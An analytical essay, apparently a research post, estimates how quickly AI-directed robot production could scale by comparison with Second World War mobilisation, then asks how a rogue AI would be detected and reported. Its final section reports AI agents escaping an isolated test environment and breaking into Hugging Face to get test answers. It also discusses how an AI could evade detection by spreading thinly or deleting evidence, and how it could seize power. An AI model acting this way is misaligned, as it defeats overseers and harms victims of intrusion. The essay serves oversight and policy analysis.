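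Business Insider reports that Ford's first aircraft took off on 15 May 1942, but the official history lists Ford's deliveries only from September. The May aircraft was probably a one-off, since regular production was still months away.

The next year and a half went badly because Ford's methods depended on repeating one design, and the army kept changing it. The army had already issued eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. One batch of 372 modifications took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, and adding a new gun turret in the nose in 1943 took nearly as much work. Ford eventually began making aircraft in blocks, finishing a set number to the old design while engineers prepared the line for the next design.

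Willow Run was also short of workers. Ford and the government had assumed that people would commute to the plant, which stood in farmland well outside Detroit. RallyPoint's *Land Cleared for Ford’s Willow Run Plant* describes how recruiters sought workers in the South, managers hired women in large numbers, and builders put up housing for employees. The plant eventually employed over 42,000 people, less than half the number Sorensen had forecast.

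Critics called Ford's Willow Run plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wartime waste, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943 and was unimpressed by Ford's explanations. As late as September 1943, air force officials had lost hope that Ford would meet its schedule and suggested that the government take over the plant. The War Department decided against this but put heavy pressure on Ford, which seems to have helped.

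In April 1944 Willow Run finally reached Sorensen's target. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum, records 453 bombers built in 468 working hours that month, though the official history puts the monthly peak at 428, in August. By the end of the war Ford had built nearly 6,800 complete B-24s and 1,893 kits.

| Stage | Dates | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to contract | October 1940 to March 1941 | 5 | Negotiation, choice of aircraft, planning the production method |
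| Contract to first deliveries | March 1941 to September 1942 | 18 | Construction, tooling, a much larger plan, design changes |
| First deliveries to one bomber an hour | September 1942 to April 1944 | 19 | Design changes, shortages of workers and housing, learning to build the aircraft |

The total is three and a half years. Alexander's three years is about right counting from when construction began, but three years after Knudsen's appeal the plant had only just escaped a government takeover. The "bomber an hour" rate counts only working hours. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so it averaged roughly one bomber every hour and a half over the full week.

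Politics caused very little of this delay. Even if all five months before the contract count as politics, though they included Sorensen's engineering work, they make up about an eighth of the total. Ford had almost no permits to wait for, so a special economic zone would have saved it little time. An AI could speed up a second Willow Run only through better tools, better planning or needing fewer workers.

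Machine tools were a problem everywhere. Wanek notes that in 1940 some 200 small companies, averaging fewer than 100 employees, supplied most of American industry's machine tools. Orders took six to 12 months to arrive. The toolmakers were afraid to expand in case the orders stopped, and some customers hoarded machines that other factories needed. The government responded by buying tools in bulk before anyone had asked for them, starting with $235 million worth in May 1941, so that contractors could draw on a common pool.

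A simpler factory could be ready sooner. Chrysler's tank plant in Detroit, which the government also paid for, was built between September 1940 and April 1941. Chrysler had to scrap the first design before production began, and the plant was not fully operational until early 1942, but this was still much faster than Willow Run. Aircraft were among the hardest things to mass-produce during the war, which makes Willow Run a demanding example.

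### Synthetic rubber and artillery shells

Synthetic rubber was closer to a new industry than Ford's bomber production, which began with factories, engineers and a bomber that already flew. The United States imported nearly all its rubber from South-East Asia, and Japan conquered the plantations early in 1942. American companies had made only a few hundred tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941. By 1945 they were making about 70,000 tons a month, enough to replace the lost imports. Hacker repeats a figure of more than 1.4 million tons a year by the end of the war, but this looks too high, since 70,000 tons a month is 840,000 a year.

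The government had begun preparing in June 1940, when it set up a company to stockpile rubber, so the whole effort took four years or more. It built very little for much of the first two years, because synthetic rubber was experimental and too risky for private investors, and natural rubber was still arriving by ship. But the chemistry was already known. German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber before the war, and American companies agreed to pool their patents within two weeks of Pearl Harbor.

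Political disputes also continued after the United States had lost nine-tenths of its rubber supply. Members of Congress from farming states wanted manufacturers to make rubber from grain alcohol, while the government's programme relied mainly on petroleum. In the summer of 1942 Congress passed a bill to create a separate agency for rubber from farm products. Roosevelt vetoed it and appointed a committee of three, whose report a month later largely settled the dispute.

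Artillery shells are a less encouraging case. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian guns fired shells far faster than Western factories could replace them. The United States was then making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. It aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but by mid-2025 was making roughly 40,000. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the 12 months to March 2024 and delivered about half by the deadline. McCoy (2025), in *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base*, calls the war a "strategic shock" that exposed the gap between American defence strategy and industry.

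A shell is much simpler than a bomber, so complexity can't explain this. American shell output rose about threefold in three years, while tank output rose about 75-fold between 1940 and 1942, though from almost nothing. Some obstacles were physical. For example, the United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s and had to import it. But manufacturers also hesitated to build plants without long contracts, much as the aircraft companies had in 1940, and governments were slow to offer them. Once funding was in place, construction could be quick. Germany's Rheinmetall began building a shell factory in Lower Saxony in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later.

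Russia, which was fighting the war itself, was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month by early 2024, according to NATO estimates. Western governments called Ukraine's defence vital but never told a carmaker to stop making cars. Russia had also kept more of its old factories, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that governments convert industry quickly only when a war is urgent for their own country.

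### What made the speed possible, and how much of it remains

The American mobilisation needed an agreed enemy more than anything else on Alexander's list. Germany's conquest of most of western Europe did not persuade Americans to accept wartime controls, but the attack on Pearl Harbor changed the politics within weeks. A race with China might play the same part today, though so far the rivalry has brought faster environmental reviews and data centres on federal land, which is far less than the War Production Board did at its first meeting. An AI that wanted a full mobilisation would have to wait for a shock as large as Pearl Harbor, or convince a government that one was coming.

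The shock also produced emergency powers. The government stopped antitrust prosecutions of companies doing war work, let officials negotiate contracts without competitive bids, and suspended limits on working hours. The army cut its purchasing procedures from 1,500 pages to about 100. Most of these powers lapsed after the war, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 preserved some, such as the power to put government orders ahead of private ones. Congress has to keep renewing much of the act. President Trump invoked it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. GM, which had already started work with a small ventilator company, delivered 30,000 in about five months. Rapid conversion is still possible when the product is fairly simple, the design exists and nearly everyone agrees there is an emergency.

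A large new factory would be harder to start quickly. Ford's crews were felling trees in the same month as the contract. Today a plant that depended on federal money would normally need an environmental review under a 1970 law, and opponents could challenge that review in court. Congress could waive the law, as it waived others in the 1940s. But Hacker warns planners not to assume that an emergency will remove such restrictions, because domestic politics was an obstacle even during the Second World War.

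Of the conditions that made wartime conversion fast, money is the most obviously present now. Between 1940 and 1945 the government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in American aircraft plants. It often repaid contractors all their approved costs plus a fixed fee, so they could start work before knowing what the job would cost. Some of the money was wasted. One plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two aircraft. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without a war, so an AI that could direct such spending might need much less government money than Ford did.

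Money would not have been enough without existing industry. Hacker stresses that the United States was already the world's leading manufacturer and that the Depression had left much of its capacity idle. The historian Alan Gropman, whom Hacker quotes, thinks wartime production "was no miracle", since output had grown at a similar rate in the early 1920s. The new factories also needed suppliers and skilled workers nearby. When the War Department wanted plants deep inland, away from possible attack, manufacturers resisted, and Knudsen told the army's chief of staff, "We can't move Detroit." A special economic zone in an empty desert would have the same problem, at least until robots can do most of the work.

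Hacker argues that the industrial base behind America's mobilisation in the 1940s has largely gone. The United States now accounts for about 16 per cent of world manufacturing and China for 29 per cent. In 2023, China made more than 12 times as much steel as the United States. American manufacturing has lost 4.8 million jobs since 1990, and the country is much less able to mass-produce precision tools and electronic components than it was. Wanek adds that many modern weapons may be too complex for converted civilian factories to make, though he still thinks a reserve of civilian manufacturers would be worth having. Hacker concludes that the 1940s mobilisation is more useful as an aspiration than as a model.

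This conclusion seems right for advanced missiles, which are Hacker's main concern, but it is less clear for robots. American factories still build about ten million vehicles a year, well over twice as many as in 1940, and a car plant has many of the suppliers and skills that a robot maker would want. Hacker's argument applies better to chips. A carmaker could learn to make aircraft engines in two years, but no ordinary factory can be turned into an advanced chip plant, and existing chip plants have little of the idle capacity that factories had after the Depression.

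Planning also helped, even though Roosevelt rejected the main plan. Army officials had surveyed thousands of factories between the wars, and more than 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies on their lists. From 1938 Congress also allowed "educational orders", small contracts that let a manufacturer practise making a weapon before anyone needed it in bulk. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one such order saved it a year on the army's new rifle. The planners were much worse at forecasting. They thought that equipping an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper, but the true figure was almost ten million.

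Hacker finds little mobilisation planning in the United States today, partly because its armed forces have prepared for short wars. An AI could probably write better plans than the army's, and quickly. Getting a factory to practise would be harder, and Winchester's year came from that practice.

America also had time and safety, because its allies did most of the fighting while it built factories, and no enemy could bomb them. Hacker cites a 2024 estimate by the data company Govini that 25 well-chosen attacks could now cripple much of America's capacity to make advanced weapons. A government that mobilised for an AI race would have to worry that its rival might strike before the factories were ready.

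Almost all of these doubts concern the United States. China has the steel and toolmakers, and in 2022 it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If an AI had the Chinese government's support, it would have many of the industrial resources that Knudsen had in Detroit.

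## Whether AI-directed robot production could match wartime speed

*AI 2027* argues that if bureaucrats in the 1940s could convert industry to wartime production in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Scott Alexander, discussing this argument in an Astral Codex Ten post, says he is sceptical of it but has only "vague heuristics" to set against colleagues who have studied the question. If the AIs do get the money, government help and factories he expects, the remaining question is how long the physical work would take.

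*AI 2027* estimates that a million superintelligences could direct the conversion to robot production about five times as fast as the conversion in the Second World War, but calls this a very uncertain guess. The wartime conversion took about three years, so this one would take about seven months. In the scenario, the two governments set up their special economic zones around the middle of 2028, and by the end of that year the factories are making a million robots a month.

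The inference depends on intelligence shortening every stage of the work equally, which is doubtful. At Willow Run, a superintelligence might have eliminated the five months before the contract and cut the 19 months of design changes, hiring and learning to four, because it would make fewer mistakes. If it had also halved the 18 months of building and tooling, the total would have been 13 months. So one year isn't absurd for a single factory if its machines arrive on time. Making millions of robots is harder, because it takes many factories at once, and all their suppliers have to expand too.

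### Todd's estimate

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, made the calculation that Alexander relies on for the number of robots. Todd weighs the output of the world's car factories and asks how many robots would weigh the same:

- 90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg
- 135 billion kg × 50 per cent = 67.5 billion kg
- 67.5 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 840 million robots a year

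The 50 per cent is Todd's allowance for what the factories would lose by switching to a different product. He rounds the result to a billion and thinks production could reach that level in under five years.

Todd also explains why factory owners would want to convert. Humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each when he wrote. If the cost falls by 20 per cent with every doubling of production, as it did for solar panels, a thousandfold increase in production would cut it to about $10,000. He expects a robot eventually to cost less than $1 an hour to run, which he estimates is between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of a worker in a rich country. American carmakers resisted conversion in 1941 because they were making good money from cars. If Todd's costs are even roughly right, their successors would make much more from robots, and would not need an order from a body like the War Production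 Board to stop making cars.

Todd's timeline is much longer if car factories turn out to be unsuitable for making robots. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. At 30 per cent annual growth, which many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether car factories can make robots, and Todd asks readers who know about manufacturing to tell him.

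### Kokotajlo's two guesses

Todd had shared the estimate in his post *Once robots can do physical jobs*. Kokotajlo responded in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong with what he called "wild guesses" for two cases.

In the first scenario, humans run everything but treat humanoid robots as the key to winning a world war. Kokotajlo guesses that robot production would grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. But he also says that production of combat aircraft grew tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then roughly doubled each year. At those rates, production would rise from 10,000 robots to 100,000 after one year and 1.6 million after five. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years running "sounds like a lot" and that wartime industry had not quite managed it.

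In the second case, superintelligences direct the whole process and the government waives red tape, perhaps because they have persuaded it to. Kokotajlo guesses that production would then reach a billion robots a year within about a year, and that most of them would be much better than today's. One of his reasons is that a superintelligence would need far less practice than a company does. With the records of firms such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics, it might need only a week to plan how to refit existing factories and six months to do it. This would raise output a hundredfold, to about a million robots a year.

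Kokotajlo's other main reason is that organisations already differ greatly in speed. SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, even though both need metal, engines and launch sites. He argues that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk as Musk is ahead of his competitors, so he expects another large gain. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up was plausible. The comparison shows that physical bottlenecks explain only part of a typical company's slowness, but it is weaker evidence that the fastest company could become five times faster again. Even SpaceX took six years from its founding to reach orbit.

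Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots is also about 80 times the annual production rate in his own scenario, *AI 2027*. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and a year later factories are making 12 million robots a year.

### Lithium, precision parts and repairs

Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that weight was the right way to compare cars with robots, because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car in a much smaller space, and so needs more machining per kilogram. One commenter suggested counting robot parts as twice as much work as the same weight of car parts. Todd accepted this but thought it mattered little for an estimate meant only to be right to within a factor of ten. Someone else replied that cars and robots use the same kinds of batteries, motors and sensors, and that robots don't need the giant presses used to make car bodies.

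Shortages of raw materials might also limit production. Todd had seen a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, and a commenter added that supplies of neodymium, a metal used in strong magnets, were already tight. Todd wanted to explore such bottlenecks but had no answer to them yet.

The objection about maintenance came from someone who had often flown to Monterrey, a Mexican city full of new factories, and found that most of the other passengers were technicians, many of them on their way to repair machines. Todd had not expected repairs to matter much for a robot that lasts only three years. A commenter pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. Todd conceded that his estimate of hardware costs might be too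 low by a factor of two.

Lee raises the same problem in the debate with Cotra. Making many robots is of little use if each one has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Durability matters even more for self-sufficiency than for profit, because it limits how many robots can be working at once. If factories make ten million a year and each robot lasts three years, the robot workforce stops growing at 30 million, when all new robots go to replacing broken ones. If each lasts six months, it stops at five million. An AI that still depended on people would need them for repairs longer than for assembly.

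### The Epoch AI study

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them was almost unlimited. They start from about 16,000 humanoids made in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

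They then look at what happened to other products after a sudden surge in demand. The table shows the annual growth factor (each year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after the surge. The last column divides the "after" figure by the "before" figure.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
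| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases, excluding rubber (the highest) and drones (the lowest). They apply this to a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. At that rate, output grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the shock would raise this to about 3.5- to 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

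Rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, and American tank production grew 4.47-fold. Both figures are within the range that Denain and Rivière assume for humanoids, so they are in effect assuming that robot makers could match the fastest wartime growth with human managers and no superintelligence. Leaving out rubber should therefore not bias the result downwards, even though humanoids are also a small new industry.

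Denain and Rivière lower the estimate when they consider what the robots would need. Factories are the first constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though refitting an existing American car plant takes only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those are small numbers for the world economy, so construction time would cause much more of the delay than a shortage of workers.

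Parts are the second constraint, though most are plentiful. Factories make seven billion cameras a year, for example. The lithium objection also looks weaker. The world produces about two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and a humanoid's battery holds roughly two, so building a billion robots in a year would take about as much battery capacity as the world now produces in that time. Battery production would have to expand greatly, but by far less than tenfold.

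The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox at each major joint that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Factories worldwide make about three million planetary reducers, the type that carries heavy loads, each year, and Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output, and only if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. Hands with many separately moving fingers could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

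Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need precision of micrometres instead of nanometres and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10 to 30 times after a shock. Designers could also use fewer reducers. Robots with simple grippers can already do precise work when the software is good enough, so better AI may reduce the need for precise hardware. Redesigning robots is probably the most promising way for a superintelligence to overcome the limit on reducer supply, since it is faster than building a gear industry.

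With both constraints included, Denain and Rivière's estimates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock, are as follows:

- **1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year** is clearly achievable.
- **5 to 10 million** is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule.
- **More than 15 million** would require things to go unusually well.

Drone production could grow faster because it doesn't need purpose-built factories. Ukrainian makers started in small workshops and reached more than two million a year, and Denain and Rivière think world production could reach 100 to 200 million by the same date. An AI that meant to take power by force could therefore have weapons well before it had robot workers, and would still need people to keep the power stations running.

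### Why Todd's figure is about a hundred times higher

The difference is partly because Todd allows almost five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three and assume that much of the first is spent building factories. Two more years of growth at the wartime pace would raise Denain and Rivière's plausible range to 60 million to 300 million.

The larger problem is Todd's use of weight. His figures imply that a car factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière compare factories by floor space and find that a square foot produces about as many humanoids in a year as it does cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would give roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. This comparison is also shaky, because it relies on production targets for an American robot factory that has so far made only a few hundred a year. But it at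 least compares assembly lines, whereas a car's weight is mostly in its body and frame, and is a poor guide to how many gearboxes a factory can produce.

The gap is wider for planetary reducers. At six per robot, 840 million humanoids would need about five billion a year, roughly 1,700 times what the world makes now. Todd's estimate shows that the world has enough metal and factory space for an enormous number of robots, but not that anyone could make the parts within five years.

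Denain and Rivière's figures could be too low for a different reason. The two assume ordinary human engineers and managers throughout, and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, which they think would matter only after the first large wave. Because their study doesn't model Kokotajlo's case, it can't refute his second guess. In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière consider a slightly lower rate plausible after three years under human management. To match the scenario, a superintelligence would have to be at least three times as fast as people, even counting the time spent waiting for buildings to go up.

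### When robots build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) covers the feedback that Epoch AI sets aside. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, studies the transition to advanced AI and describes the note as rough. The note divides the process into three phases, each relying less on humans than the one before.

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and the AI tells them how to do their jobs better and reorganises the factory around them. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This phase needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as the AI was capable enough. But it needs more human consent than any later phase, because millions of people would have to agree to let a machine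 watch and instruct them all day, and employers and regulators would have to allow it.

The tenfold figure looks optimistic. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses official American data showing that the best manufacturing plants produce about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same labour, machines and materials. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects things like location and pricing. Better management would then raise productivity by closer to 10 or 15 per cent than the 200 per cent implied by Forethought's threefold estimate, though that estimate may refer to labour productivity alone.

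In the second phase, robots replace the human workers and make the parts for more factories and robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. American manufacturers use about $2 of buildings and machines to produce $1 of value a year, so by one of Forethought's calculations, the stock would double in two years if they produced only more buildings and machines. Good AI management might halve that time. The robots would no longer need human labour, but somebody would still have to let them use land, minerals and electricity. They would also need a large initial stock of machines, which humans own.

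The third phase is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things and copy themselves. Smaller things generally reproduce faster. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it treats a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for machines. The AI would need laboratories and equipment at first, but after that it might need almost nothing from people. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own, and adds that hardly anyone has tried to work out how long an AI would need to develop a particular technology of this kind. Until someone does, it is hard to judge whether nanotechnology would make permits irrelevant.

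Binder's calculations support Forethought's estimate for the second phase but suggest a slow start. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses government tables of what American industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without any new technology. Today's economy is poorly set up for this because, according to the second part of the series, the country "simply does not produce enough of the stuff that makes stuff". Machinery is 1.1 per cent of current American output, according to the first part, but would have to be about 17 per cent in an economy growing as fast as it could. American planners had the same problem with machine tools in 1940.

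The first doubling would therefore take several years. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, which is close to the upper end of what Denain and Rivière get from the wartime record. Binder doesn't assume superintelligence, so a cleverer AI might do better. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the one-year forecast, because Binder expects yearly doubling once the robot economy is fully built, and *AI 2027* needs much faster growth at the beginning. *AI 2027* explains the difference by saying that a young robot economy can buy or take over what it needs from the human one. That would help more with steel and trucks, which are plentiful, than with scarce parts like reducers.

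### Which delays a government could waive

A government could remove the delays from permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits by changing the law. How much time this would save depends on where the factory is. China already builds in six to nine months what takes two years or more in the West, so the extra 15 months or so are not physically necessary. Regulation explains only part of the gap, since Chinese builders also have nearby suppliers and plenty of experienced crews, which waiving American rules would not provide. Waivers would save the most time on new factories on empty land, and much less on converting existing car plants, which already takes under a year in the United States.

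Queues are harder to classify. Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years because so many others have ordered first. A government can move one customer to the front of the queue, as the Defense Production Act allows. This works well for the first few robot factories, but not once robot factories need more transformers than the whole industry makes. Each transformer they take also makes another customer, such as a hospital or a housing estate, wait longer.

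The shortage of reducers is mostly physical. Making more of them requires building more gear factories and fitting them with machine tools. Government money and guaranteed orders would help, as they would have with artillery shells, but waiving permit requirements would do almost nothing, because permits aren't what limits the world's supply.

Other delays would remain under any government. To estimate how fast an automated economy could build, Binder assumes no regulatory delays and robot crews that work day and night at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. Even then, concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant has to run for a while before most of its chips work. Even in an established plant, an advanced chip currently takes about 90 days to make. Binder thinks robot crews could cut the construction time for a large factory to between three and six months.

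These remaining delays would do little to slow a robot economy once it was large. In Binder's model, it would double every 10 or 11 months if construction took no time, and every 14 months if buildings took about two years to put up. The delays matter far more at the start, when the AI has to wait for the first robot factories to open. If a government waived every rule on the day it was asked, the first converted car plants would probably open six to ten months later, and existing reducer makers could then supply them with parts for about half a million robots a year. Reaching tens of millions would take at least one more round of building, this time of gear factories and the machine tools to equip them.

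## Detecting a rogue AI and finding its source

The first converted robot factories would take six to ten months to open, but that delay helps people only if someone notices that an AI has gone rogue and works out which one. A breach in July 2026 gives some idea of how long these two stages of the response can take, although the AI in that case was only trying to cheat on a test.

### The Hugging Face breach

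OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack flawed software. It ran the agents in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

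Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the break-in. Staff then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. They still could not identify which AI had attacked them, so they reported the break-in to the police without naming a culprit.

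OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at the company had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call that day decided that the test could continue. The agents took their first action against Hugging Face on 9 July and their last on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

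Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI found that its agents had broken into some of its own systems, and it began cancelling the login credentials involved, some of which belonged to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel those, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI told the public the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

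Hugging Face therefore took about four days to detect and stop the agents, and identifying them took another week. That is quick for a cyberattack, but it depended on some luck. Nobody traced the attack from Hugging Face back to OpenAI. OpenAI discovered it because it still had its own records, and it was willing to ask for help. If an AI had copied itself to computers its developer didn't know about and deleted the evidence, the developer might have had no reason to contact anyone.

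### Who would notice first

The developer ought to notice first, since it can record everything its models do on its own computers. But according to an OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform, while it does not by default monitor the separate system where it evaluates models. Booth also reports that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic found out when the model emailed a researcher, which an AI planning a takeover would presumably avoid doing.

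Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, find that detection relies mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on which warning signs are best. Detection is even harder for models that anyone can download, because people can run and modify them with nobody watching.

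Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, might notice a customer that suddenly wanted thousands of machines. They can see the payments and the traffic, but usually not what the work is for, so an AI that paid its bills would look much like any other customer. It could also spread itself thinly, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which worked from many short-lived virtual computers and kept moving their control point between public online services. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers share more information, including who is using large amounts of computing power.

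Intelligence agencies have more powers than any company, but their record of detecting quiet intrusions is mixed. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. Customers began installing the updates in March, and the hackers got into several US government departments. The security company FireEye discovered the operation only in December, while investigating a breach of its own network.

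In both the SolarWinds and Hugging Face cases, a victim discovered the attack. Victims are probably also the most likely to discover an AI that breaks into systems, though only after it has started. Relying on victims works badly when an AI gains power by being useful. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 leaves no victim with a reason to call the police, and only the developer's own researchers detect anything in time.

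Employees may therefore be the best source of early warnings about this kind of AI. Somani and colleagues want governments to set up channels for AI companies' staff to report dangers, and to protect those who use them. California's new law does some of this by barring AI companies from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger to the public.

### Reporting deadlines

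Whoever notices a rogue AI probably can't order much of a response, so the warning has to reach someone who can. On 27 June, the warning got no further than the staff on call at OpenAI. Several governments now require developers to pass such warnings on.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

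New York's RAISE Act gives AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines that depend on the harm. For high-risk systems, such as software that helps run a power grid, the act sets deadlines of between two and 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident.

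The strictest deadline is still only a proposal. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers who discover an incident should have to tell a government agency at once, with 24 hours as the outer limit.

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident | In force |
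| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | In force from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | discovers the incident | Proposal |

All of these deadlines start running only once the developer knows something about the incident, so none of them addresses late discovery. Under the European code, the developer must know that its own model was involved, so the deadline runs from attribution. OpenAI reached that point on 20 July and went public on 21 July. It would have met almost any deadline in the table, even though its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems 11 days earlier and its own monitoring tool had raised the alarm 23 days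 earlier.

Cutting SB 53's reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would save up to two weeks after discovery, but the SolarWinds hackers went undiscovered for nine months. For a fast takeover, how developers find incidents and how actively they search for them matter more than the length of the deadline. Ortega leaves both questions open. A tighter deadline might even give a developer a reason to search less, since the deadline only starts to run once it discovers an incident.

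### Which incidents count

The definitions of a reportable incident leave larger gaps than the deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
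- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A covert takeover might begin with an AI copying itself onto thousands of computers without injuring anybody. Only the rule about deception could then apply. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this rule arguably didn't require the developer to report even the Hugging Face breach. The agents may not have tried to hide their actions, and it is doubtful that a break-in with limited costs and no injuries showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

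Arnold and Llerena also point out that determining whether a model was deceptive takes the very information a report is supposed to provide. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said publicly that the version New York's legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

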